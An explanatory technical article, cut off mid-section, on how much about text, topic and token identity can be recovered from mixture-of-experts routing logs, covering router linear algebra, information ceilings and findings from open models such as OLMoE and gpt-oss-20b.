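# What text meaning and task can be read from mixture-of-experts routing weights

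## How a router chooses experts and what record it leaves

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of input. A small component in each layer, the router, picks which experts run. This design saves computation. For example, OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them on any one piece of text (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., *OLMoE*, 2024). The design has also become the usual way to build large models. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), Ye, Yuan and Sharkey report that all ten of the top-ranked models with published architectures are mixtures of experts.

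For each token and layer, an engineer can log which experts ran and how highly the router scored them. The log contains no words. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the text someone could still work out from it, and the answer depends a good deal on which version of the log they have.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 201,088 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector, its hidden state (2,880 numbers long in gpt-oss-20b), then revises that vector layer by layer. It uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

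Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from the tokens that came before, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced an influential version of the mixture-of-experts design, writes the two steps as

u = Attention(h) + h

h′ = FFN(u) + u

with some normalisation left out. The "+ h" and "+ u" matter here. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, so a vector deep in the network can still carry traces of the original token along with whatever context attention has mixed in. The token "bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans, and the two vectors drift apart from there.

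### Inside the mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer swaps the single feed-forward network for N of them, each with its own parameters, and runs only k of the N on any given token. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's hidden state (after attention, so strictly the u above, though most papers just write h) to give one score per expert:

g = Wh

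These scores are the routing logits. Softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, the routing weights:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores, runs only those, multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight, and adds the results.

A toy case with four experts and k = 2 shows the whole procedure. Let the hidden state be (2, 1, 0), and let the router's rows be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Multiplying each row by the hidden state gives the logits 2, 1, −1 and 1.5. Softmax gives weights of about 0.49, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.30. The top two experts are 1 and 4, so the layer's output is 0.49 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.30 times the output of expert 4. Experts 2 and 3 never run. (Every row of W has a zero in third place, so the third number in the hidden state could be anything at all without moving a single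 logit, a small instance of what a linear router misses.)

Models differ in how they compute the weights. OLMoE takes the softmax over all the experts, as above. OpenAI's gpt-oss models take it over only the selected experts, which would give weights of 0.62 and 0.38 in the toy case. Some models use a sigmoid instead of softmax. The choice of softmax doesn't affect which experts run, and a researcher who has saved the logits can compute either kind of weight afterwards.

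Load balancing also shapes the log. Without it, training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts and leave the others unused. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without load balancing, its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. To prevent this, developers commonly add a penalty proportional to Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the routing probability it receives over a batch. Others adjust a bias on each expert's score according to how far its load is from the average, which is one of several variants that *Function Over Form* (2026) compares.

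If a router collapsed and sent every token to the same experts, its log would contain almost no information. Load balancing prevents that, but Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the pressure to use all experts about equally could keep them from specialising in particular kinds of text. For its Qwen3 models, Qwen (2025) computes the load-balancing penalty over the whole training batch, with the stated aim of encouraging specialisation. In either case, the pressure acts on each expert's total share of tokens and does not dictate where any one token goes.

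### The models that recur

Researchers need access to a model's internals to log its routing, so they use open models, often the same five. The figures for OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and those for DeepSeekMoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE come from *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026). The last column is calculated from N and k.

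| Model | Mixture-of-experts layers | Routed experts per layer (N) | Experts chosen per token (k) | Shared experts | Possible expert choices per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 4.4 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 75 million |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 487,635 |

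Shared experts run on every token, whatever the router chooses. Qwen1.5-MoE has four of them alongside its sixty routed experts. They affect the model's output but add no information to the routing log, because their entry is the same for every token. DeepSeekMoE-16B has 27 layers with routers and one ordinary feed-forward layer without one, so some papers give its depth as 28.

The number of possible choices, shown in the last column, limits how much one layer's expert choice can convey. In gpt-oss-20b a single layer has 35,960 possible choices for a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so one layer cannot identify every token. Two layers together allow about 1.3 billion combinations, which is enough to do so. In OLMoE one layer has far more possible choices than any vocabulary has entries. Designers did not pick these numbers to make routing readable. *DeepSeekMoE* argues for many small experts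 because they allow more combinations. Sixteen experts with two active give 120, and splitting each of the sixteen into four, with eight active, gives 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation. Real text may use only a small fraction of the available combinations, and those it does use may track something uninteresting.

### Five versions of the log

The most detailed record is the vector of routing logits, which is (2, 1, −1, 1.5) in the toy case. The full routing weights determine these logits up to a constant added to all of them. For example, (12, 11, 9, 11.5) gives the same weights, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, join the weights from all layers into one vector per token. Its length is the number of layers times the number of experts per layer, which *Reproducible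 Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) puts at 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The expert choice is the set of selected experts, without any scores. In the toy case it is {1, 4}, which does not show that expert 1 scored higher than expert 4, or that expert 2 came much closer to selection than expert 3. A token's routing trace consists of its expert choices across all layers. Security researchers worry about the situation where someone has access to this trace because they can observe which experts ran, even though they cannot see the arithmetic.

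Ye and colleagues instead use expert paths, which keep only the top-scoring expert at each layer over a run of layers. Their paths cover layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, so each path is a sequence of nine expert numbers. A path omits the other chosen experts but shows which one scored highest, which a trace does not. For example, a second token with logits (1.5, 1, −1, 2) has the same expert choice as the first token, {1, 4}, so their traces match, but its path entry is 4 where the first token's was 1.

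The coarsest record describes a whole text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) counts how often each expert runs at a given layer and divides by the total number of activations, which is the number of tokens times k. This gives the layer's part of an expert-use profile. Suppose three tokens have the expert choices {1, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4} at one layer. Expert 1 ran three times out of six, expert 2 once, expert 3 never and expert 4 twice, so the profile for that layer is (0.50, 0.17, 0, 0.33). The profile doesn't record the order of the tokens or which experts ran together.

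A result for one kind of record therefore may not hold for another. Recovering a property from the full routing weights does not show that it can be recovered from the expert choices alone. A property missing from the expert-use profile may still be present in the traces that were averaged to produce it.

### What it takes to recover something

A property is recoverable from a routing record if some procedure identifies it correctly more often than a stated baseline. The procedure is usually a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on records with known labels and then test on new ones. How much the result shows depends mostly on the baseline. If 90% of the texts are English, a program that always answers "English" is right 90% of the time, so a probe that is right 92% of the time is barely better. Properties related to meaning call for a harder baseline, a classifier that is given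 the words themselves. A probe may well identify biology texts from routing only because the routing reveals the token "enzyme".

Other studies compare records directly, without training anything. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The profile above has activation counts (3, 1, 0, 2), and its similarity to a second text with counts (0, 3, 2, 1) is 5/14, or about 0.36. Real profiles are seldom this dissimilar, because entries are never negative and load balancing pushes usage toward an even spread. Even unrelated texts can therefore score high, so a similarity of 0.9 between two medical texts is informative only when compared with the similarity between, for example, a medical text and a cooking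 recipe.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a text is equally likely to be French or German, the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing whether an expert ran removes the whole bit if that expert runs on every French text and no German ones, and removes none of it if the expert runs equally often on both. Researchers often rescale the measure so that 1 means a perfect match. Li and Zhou clustered the same texts once by routing weights and once by hidden states, and found a normalised mutual information of 0.29 between the two groupings. The groupings therefore overlap only partly, and the figure alone does not show which is closer to meaning.

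The most demanding procedure uses a decoder, a model that predicts the original text from routing records. The baseline has to account for what the decoder can predict from general patterns of language alone, such as "of" after "the United States".

None of these procedures shows that the model uses the property they recover. Ye and colleagues point out, about earlier work on routing, that the hidden state encodes language, syntax and meaning, and the router is a linear function of the hidden state, so routing should correlate with all three whatever drives the choice of expert. For example, if a router sent every token after a line break to expert 2, a probe could separate code from prose very well by counting visits to expert 2, because code has many line breaks, even though nothing in the router had to do with programming.

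Finding out what a routing decision does requires changing it. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to mathematics problems and, at one token and one layer at a time, replaced the chosen experts with other sets of the same size. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the replacement sets gave the actual next token an average probability above 90% for about 79% of tokens. On those tokens, the router's own choice gave it 99.6% and the best replacement 99.8%. So for most tokens, the choice among these sets hardly affected the prediction, however much a probe might have read from it. On the hardest 7% of tokens, though, the best replacement raised the probability from 40% to 61%. The replacements came only from the 32 highest-scoring experts, so the test covers near alternatives and doesn't show what a random reassignment would do.

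The router multiplies a hidden state that, as Wang and colleagues put it, depends on both the token and its context, so what a probe picks up from routing could come from either. Routing may follow the word, with a token going to much the same experts wherever it occurs. In that case, any topic or task that shows up in the log comes from the text's vocabulary. Alternatively, routing may follow the meaning, so that tokens with the same role in their contexts go to the same experts even when they are different words in different languages.

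## What a single router can and cannot read

Whether routing follows a word or its meaning depends partly on how much information about each can reach the router's scores. A router reduces a hidden state with thousands of entries to a few dozen scores, so most of the hidden state is lost. Linear algebra sets exact limits on what the scores can retain, but experiments are needed to determine how much a trained router retains within those limits.

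### Directions that change no score

The toy router does not use the third coordinate of the hidden state, so (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, 0) both get the logits 2, 1, −1 and 1.5.

More generally, adding a vector at right angles to every row of the router matrix W changes no logit. Only changes within the row space of W matter, meaning the vectors that one can build by adding up multiples of its rows. With E experts there are E rows, and they span at most E dimensions. The router in gpt-oss-20b has 32 rows for a hidden state with 2,880 entries, so at least 2,848 dimensions have no effect on a given layer's logits. (The toy router falls short of its limit. Its four rows span only two dimensions, because rows 3 and 4 are combinations of rows 1 and 2.)

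Real routers are slightly more complicated. The standard form that Yoon and colleagues describe also adds a bias, a fixed number, to each expert's score. The bias makes some experts more popular, but it is the same for every token, so it adds no information about the text. Normalisation matters a little more. In Wang and colleagues' version, the router multiplies a normalised copy of the hidden state, and normalisation usually divides a vector by its overall size. Raising the third coordinate to 5 would then shrink the other two, and every logit, to about 41% of their former size. The experts would keep their ranking if the router had no bias, but the softmax weights would move closer together. The right-angle rule is therefore exact for the vector that enters the router, but only approximate for the vector before normalisation.

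Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a linear router also responds only to information that a linear map can extract. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the property is whether they match. Any weighted sum of the two averages zero over the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the mismatched pairs, so no expert's score is higher on average when they match. A probe can still recover the property from the log by combining experts. For example, if four experts have rows (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and only the top one runs, each pair goes to its own expert, and the coordinates match whenever the log shows expert 1 or expert 2.

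### What softmax removes

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the weights can lose one more dimension of the hidden state. Suppose a router has two experts, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden state (a, b) gets the logits a + b and a − b. The rows span both dimensions, but a is added to both logits, so only b affects the weights. With E experts, at most E − 1 dimensions of the hidden state can affect the softmax weights.

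Trained routers use all the available dimensions, one fewer than the number of experts. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) subtracted the router's average row from every row, which removes the shift common to all experts' scores. This left 15 dimensions in a model with 16 experts, 31 with 32, 61 with 62 and 63 with 64. Scores rebuilt from those dimensions alone reproduced every expert choice and left the model's prediction loss unchanged.

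The limit drops by one dimension only with softmax. DeepSeek-V3 instead applies a sigmoid to each logit separately and balances the load with a bias on each expert, which, as *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, affects the selection but not the weights. Suppose expert 1 has a logit of 0 and a bias of 0.2, and expert 2 has a logit of 1 and no bias. The sigmoid gives 0.50 and 0.73, the biased scores are 0.70 and 0.73, and expert 2 has the higher score. If we add 2 to both logits, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.95, the biased scores are 1.08 and 0.95, and expert 1 has the higher score. Adding the same amount to every logit can therefore change which expert is selected in such a model, so the limit is E again.

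*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with another function of each separate logit, and the same applies to that function. In its first several layers, however, a fixed hash function replaces the linear router and picks the experts from the token's ID number. The log entries for those layers depend only on token identity, so "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about a river or a loan, and no probe could recover context from them.

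### The ceiling on an expert choice

With the full logits and the router matrix, one can recover every part of the hidden state that affects the logits. In the toy case, the first two logits equal the first two coordinates of the hidden state. The expert choice {1, 4} reveals much less because it omits the scores. For instance, doubling the hidden state doubles every logit but doesn't change the choice. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) notes that selection depends only on the rank order of the logits, which softmax preserves.

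Labzin and colleagues prove that the choice of experts cannot change as long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. In the toy case those scores are 1.5 and 1, so the choice does not reveal changes smaller than 0.25, even if every logit changes.

Taking the logarithm of the number of possible choices, C(n, k) for k of n experts, turns it into a ceiling in bits. One layer's choice can convey at most

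log₂ C(n, k) bits.

A single router's choice of experts for one token can carry at most 15.1 bits in gpt-oss-20b (4 of 32 experts), 32.0 in OLMoE (8 of 64) and 40.4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128). The limit is higher in more recent models, at 42.0 bits for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (6 of 384) and 48.5 for GLM-5 (8 of 256), based on the expert counts listed in *CIPHER-MoE* (2026).

These numbers are upper limits, not estimates. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, point out that a layer reaches the ceiling only if every possible set of experts is equally likely. Load balancing does not ensure this, because it evens out how often each expert is used, not how often each set is chosen. Suppose a layer with four experts sends half its tokens to {1, 2} and the other half to {3, 4}. Every expert carries the same load, but the choice conveys only one bit,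 while the ceiling for choosing 2 of 4 experts is 2.6 bits.

A router may also be unable to select some sets of experts. Suppose a hidden state has a single entry x, and three experts have rows 1, 0 and −1. Their logits are x, 0 and −x. The middle expert never has the highest score, so a router that runs only the top expert has two possible outcomes. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* shows more generally that routers with rows in such special arrangements can select fewer combinations. The routers that Labzin and colleagues measured don't have this problem, because a router that keeps all E − 1 dimensions can produce any ordering of its experts for some hidden state. Real layers stay under the ceiling because hidden states from real text occupy only part of the space. Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates for the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b add up to 206 bits per token, against a combined ceiling of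 363.

The routing choices convey fewer than those 206 bits about the word, because choices at different layers carry overlapping information, some of the variation comes from context, and rounding error on the chip can decide between two nearly tied experts.

### Splitting the hidden state in two

Ye and colleagues turned the row-space limit into a measuring tool. For each layer they compute the singular-value decomposition of the router matrix,

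W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are directions in the hidden state, at right angles to each other, and the entries of Σ give how strongly the logits respond to each direction. For the toy router, the logits respond to the direction (1, −1, 0) with strength 1.73, to (1, 1, 0) with strength 1.22, and to (0, 0, 1) not at all. Keeping only the columns with a non-zero strength gives the projection P = VVᵀ, which splits any hidden state into

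h = Ph + (h − Ph).

Ph is the router-visible part of the hidden state h, and the remainder, h − Ph, is the router-blind part. For the hidden state (2, 1, 5), these parts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The split follows from the router's weights, without training or adjustable settings, and the blind part cannot affect the router's choice at that layer.

The researchers applied the split to six models, using about two million tokens of web text. In one test, they instead looked at individual entries of the hidden state. They trained a probe to predict the top-scoring expert using only the 2% of entries with the largest average magnitude, and a baseline probe using a random 2%. The ranges below cover the layers for which the researchers list results, and the share in the fourth column is calculated from the two columns before it.

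| Model | Entries in hidden state | Experts per layer | Largest possible visible share | Accuracy from the largest 2% | Accuracy from a random 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% | 47–61% | 1–3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% | 57–78% | 4–6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% | 31–41% | 1–2% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% | 48–57% | 2–3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% | 37–72% | 2–6% |
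| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% | 50–60% | 2% |

In OLMoE, a probe can predict the top expert out of 64 around half the time from about 40 of the 2,048 entries in the hidden state (2%). Router weights also tend to be largest on the entries that are already large, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Ye and colleagues conclude that routers amplify the strongest signals in the hidden state rather than combining many faint ones. They call the 2% "causally sufficient" for the decision, which overstates the result. The probe learned its own weights, so the test shows that those entries predict the choice, but not what the model's own router would do with only those entries.

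The result also concerns only the top-scoring expert, which is the easiest one to get right. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the whole ranking, giving the router only the 1,200 directions, out of 2,048, in which hidden states vary most. The top expert seldom changed, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. Labzin and colleagues compared the router's own dimensions with an equal number of high-variance directions. A linear readout recovered at least 98.9% of the selected experts from the router's dimensions in all four of their models, but 41% to 80% from the high-variance directions. High-variance directions are therefore usually enough to pick the first expert, while the rest of the selection depends more on low-variance ones. A routing trace that lists eight experts per layer may contain detail that a path of top experts lacks.

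### What the visible and blind parts contain

Ye and colleagues then trained probes on each part separately, to predict the top expert at the same layer and at the next. The approximate accuracies were:

| Probe trained on | Top expert at this layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind part | 67% | 65% |

The 99% is a check on the method. The visible part fully determines the choice, so the missing 1% is the probe's own error.

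The blind part cannot influence the choice at that layer. The 67% arises because the two parts of a hidden state tend to vary together, so the blind part still predicts the choice. Suppose that in the toy model all French tokens have the hidden state (2, 1, 5) and all English tokens have (0, 1, −5), where the third coordinate marks the language. The French tokens go to experts 1 and 4, and the English tokens, with logits 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, go to experts 2 and 3. Anyone with the log can tell the languages apart perfectly, even though changing the third coordinate of a French token to −5 would not move it to different experts.

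Ye and colleagues measured how much the visible and blind parts each reveal about a token's language, identity and position in the text. In all six models, and at every layer, the blind part revealed more about all three. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrowed towards the first and last. They take this to mean that routing through the core of the network bypasses such surface features. That may be true in the causal sense, but a routing log may still reveal the language or the word, because a property that sits mostly in the blind part can show clearly in the log through correlated features in the visible part.

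The comparison is also uneven because in gpt-oss-20b the blind part has at least 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, and a probe with more dimensions usually recovers more information. A fair test would compare the visible part with equally small slices of the blind part, but Ye and colleagues describe no such control. Their test of token identity also covers only the 100 most common tokens. The blind part holds most of the surface information, as one would expect from its size, but whether routers selectively exclude that information remains open.

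The visible part predicts the next layer's choice correctly 35% of the time. A blind guess among 32 to 128 experts would be right about 1% to 3% of the time, so the visible part carries a good deal of information about that choice. They considered 35% low and said that it carries almost none, and that the signal "rotates" from layer to layer. Labzin and colleagues show that much of the apparent change is a change of coordinates. Each layer's router has its own axes, and axis 5 at one layer need not correspond to axis 5 at the next. When they rotated the layers' axes to line up as well as possible, a single linear rule shared by all layers explained 39% to 71% of the variance in the next layer's visible state, compared with 3% to 22% without the alignment.

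Ye and colleagues are still right about the contrast. When Labzin and colleagues compared equally small parts, the visible state was harder to predict from one layer to the next than the high-variance directions were (37% to 54% of the variance was predictable, against 79% to 86%). Routers at successive layers respond to related but changing aspects of a token, so each layer's entry in the log can add information to the previous one.

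### What one expert's activation indicates

The router has only a few dozen dimensions to represent every distinction in the text. Lasy and colleagues argue that text has far more fine-grained topics, constructions and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must receive many of them. They ask whether those an expert receives are related, as "anatomy" and "diseases" are, or a mixture of unrelated ones.

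They used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a hidden state as a short list of active features chosen from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. From the features active on a token, they predicted whether each expert would run. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines how many of the predicted activations were real with how many of the real ones the probe found, and is 1 at best. At one middle layer of gpt-oss-20b the features scored 0.73. The same number of the largest raw entries scored 0.59, and the same number of principal components 0.54. In OLMoE the gap was narrower, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.68. (At layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder was at its least accurate, the raw entries did better.)

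They then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its features would fall into one cluster. If its features were unrelated, they would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, at the deepest layer tested in each. Experts are thus somewhat more coherent than chance, but far from having a single subject each. For example, one expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

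Knowing only that a certain expert ran leaves a list of unrelated possibilities. The other experts chosen for the same token narrow the list, since a second expert that handles preprocessor directives is unlikely to handle spices too. Ye and colleagues found that following the top experts across several layers narrows it much further.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues ask when a router will treat two tokens similarly. A matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, so if two hidden states differ by a vector of length d, their logits differ by a vector no longer than d times the largest strength in the decomposition above, which is 1.73 for the toy router. Because the gap between selected and unselected scores at (2, 1, 0) is 0.5, the router sends any hidden state within 0.14 of that point to experts 1 and 4.

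Their Proposition 1 sharpens the bound by taking account of where real hidden states lie. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions in which the data vary most. Then for any two tokens i and j

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖.

The first term is the largest factor by which the router stretches vectors within those main directions, multiplied by the distance between the tokens along them. The second term covers everything else and is small if the main directions account for most of the differences between tokens. Π comes from the data, whereas Ye and colleagues' P comes from the router's weights.

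The converse fails. (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) are far apart and have identical logits. Wang and colleagues saw both halves of this when they compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits. Pairs with different hidden states had logits anywhere from nearly identical to very different, which gave the plots a triangular shape. Their abstract describes similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these plots support only "sufficient". (For the visible part alone, the converse does hold. Two tokens with nearly the same logits must have nearly the same visible parts, unless the router responds very weakly to some direction.)

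The proposition covers only logits, and a token near the boundary between two experts can still switch after a tiny change. The bound is also loose in practice. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual logit differences were far below it, and accounting for the data tightened it only modestly, because the trained router's weights already lie mostly along the directions in which the data vary.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) helps to explain that alignment. When training processes a token, it adds or subtracts a multiple of the token's hidden state, whichever lowers the loss, to or from the router rows of the experts that ran. The other experts' rows get no such update from that token. Each row thus builds up from the hidden states of the tokens sent to its expert, and the router becomes tuned to the kind of text it trained on. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling or reversing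 the tokens of ordinary texts. The highest routing weight dropped on average, so the weights partly reflect whether a text reads like normal language.

### Load balancing and shared directions

If all the tokens in a batch have something in common, that common part pushes all of them towards the same experts, and load balancing pushes back. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 works out the consequence in a simplified setting. They write each hidden state as

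hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ,

where μ is the part that all tokens share and the ξᵢ are individual deviations that average to zero. They measure imbalance as the squared distance between the average routing weights and a perfectly even 1/E for every expert. When logits are small, softmax is nearly linear:

softmax(z) ≈ 1/E + (z − z̄)/E,

where z̄ is the average logit. Averaged over all the tokens, the deviations cancel, and what remains is 1/E plus a term that depends only on Wμ. The imbalance is therefore close to

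‖Wμ − its average over the experts‖² / E².

This is zero only when μ adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. If a router were trained only for balance, its routing weights would end up not depending on whatever all its tokens share.

The assumptions are strong. Even in the toy example, the logits are too large for the linear approximation, which gives expert 3 a routing weight of −0.22 when the true value is 0.02. The simplified loss omits the share of tokens that each expert receives, which real balancing penalties include. Real routers also learn mainly to help predict text. Wang and colleagues therefore expect training to weaken the shared directions but not erase them.

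Their observations of gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing penalty, fit this. The model's hidden states within a text grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's logits do not, and the router responds less to the shared direction. The router of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was also trained with the penalty, likewise responds less to its main shared direction than to the next ones.

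They did not find the effect in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, two models trained without a balancing penalty. Moonlight is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But both models were also trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, and in Trinity Mini hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress. The absence of the penalty may be the reason, but results from these two models aren't enough to show that. If it is the reason, a plausible mechanism is that models without a penalty usually adjust a bias on each expert instead, which can cancel a constant push towards one expert without any change to the router's weights. None of these papers tests this explanation.

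Balancing removes different information from the log depending on what the tokens in a batch share. If a batch contains a single document about medicine, spreading its tokens over all the experts works against any expert specialising in medicine. In a large mixed batch, only some tokens come from medical text, so an expert can specialise in medicine without upsetting the balance. Wang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches send texts on different topics to the same experts. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that small batches encourage experts with mixed specialities. Two models of the same size could therefore produce logs that differ in how much they reveal about topic, because of a training setting that neither log shows.

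### One layer and all layers

The limits so far apply to one router at one layer. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, helps to extend them. It says that a computation cannot add information: if one quantity comes entirely from another, it cannot reveal more about anything than the original did. For any property Y of a text, and with r standing for a token's routing at layer ℓ and h for the hidden state that enters the router there,

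I(Y; r_ℓ) ≤ I(Y; h_ℓ),

where I is mutual information. No probe on one layer's routing can beat the best possible probe on the same layer's hidden state.

The inequality limits the information in the full routing log to what the hidden states of all the layers contain together. The log can hold information that the final hidden state lacks, because early routing decisions come from earlier hidden states. Suppose a French text and an English text both end where the next token is certain to be "7". The final hidden state needs to encode only "7" to predict it, so in principle it could be identical for the two texts. Even then, if layer 2 sent the French and English tokens to different experts, the routing log would contain the full bit that distinguishes the languages.

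Real models probably discard much less than this, since each layer only adds to the hidden state. Nuriyev and Kulp also cite recent work arguing that different texts almost always produce different hidden states, which would make the text recoverable from them in principle. If so, the final hidden state loses no information about the text, and a routing log, which is computed from the same text, cannot contain more. But a probe of ordinary size working with rounded numbers may well miss information that is hard to extract from the final hidden state and easy to find in the expert choices of layer 2.

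## How far routing records the word itself

Of everything a routing log might reveal, the words themselves are the easiest to account for, because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector. If routing depended mainly on that vector, the log would be a simple cipher, with a fixed code for each vocabulary entry. Some of the first studies of open mixture-of-experts models found something close to this.

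### The same token, the same experts

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, called the pattern "context-independent specialization". They trained a series of open models and plotted the share of tokens each expert received in a layer with 32 experts. When they grouped the tokens by source, such as books or code, most experts received nearly even shares. When they grouped them by vocabulary entry, the shares were very uneven. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went mainly to a few experts, even though "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" appears both in "an apple" and inside "another".

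Tokens that went to the same expert were often alike. Expert 31 often received "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 often received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 often received "=", "and" and the line break. It also received a lot of code and mathematics, which Xue and colleagues attribute to how often those three tokens occur in such text.

They then compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The experts for "ed" and "an" hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next, even though the team had cut the share of code in the training data from about half to a fifth and switched to a different training objective along the way. They suggest that the pattern reinforces itself. An expert that has processed "ed" many times handles it better than one that has never received it, so sending "ed" somewhere new raises the loss, and training reverses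 the change. If so, developers could drop the trainable router after the first stage of training, as the team proposes. (The hash-based first layers of DeepSeek-V4 are not far from that idea.)

The evidence is more limited than the name suggests. It consists of plots, mostly for a handful of tokens at one layer, and the paper doesn't report how often a token goes to its usual experts. The text claims that a token "always" goes to the same expert, but the plots show a few favoured experts.

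Wang and colleagues dispute the finding and think it arose from insufficient training. When they put "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text in gpt-oss-20b, the experts chosen for the word in each text overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. OpenMoE was a weak model, scoring 26.2% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. But its routing remained stable over about a trillion tokens of training, so it isn't obvious that more training would have changed it. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeekMoE, which they did not train. Wang and colleagues did not test their explanation. Testing it would require tracking how one word is routed in many contexts at successive checkpoints of the same model.

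OLMoE tracked routing through training but did not vary the context. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the experts chosen in a layer matched those the finished model chose for the same text, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of pretraining, up to about 80% matched. So routing settles early in a better model too, but this alone doesn't show that routing is independent of context, because a router could settle early on a rule that takes context into account.

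### Words of a kind

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer, two of which run on each token. Its developers looked for experts that specialised by topic, found no obvious pattern, and concluded that routing followed syntax. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert, even when they consisted of several tokens. The tokens that indent lines of code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, where hidden states are closest to the model's input and output.

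Another of their observations fits the cipher less well. Consecutive tokens shared experts more often than chance would predict, especially in higher layers. Neighbouring tokens are usually different vocabulary entries, so under a cipher they would share experts only if their codes happened to overlap. Repeated tokens, such as runs of indentation, could explain some of the excess, but the rest would have to come from something neighbours have in common, such as their sentence.

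Xue and colleagues also looked for context-independent specialization in Mixtral and did not find it. They suspect that Mixtral's developers started from a finished model without experts and copied its feed-forward network eight times to make the experts. The experts would then have begun training nearly identical, in a model that had already learned to represent context. On this view, context-independent specialization is mainly a feature of models that had routers from the start. This is a guess based on a social-media post about how Mixtral was made.

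OLMoE did have routers from the start, and its developers put numbers on the pattern. For a vocabulary entry x and an expert E, they define vocabulary specialization as

(occurrences of x for which E is the top-scoring expert) / (all occurrences of x).

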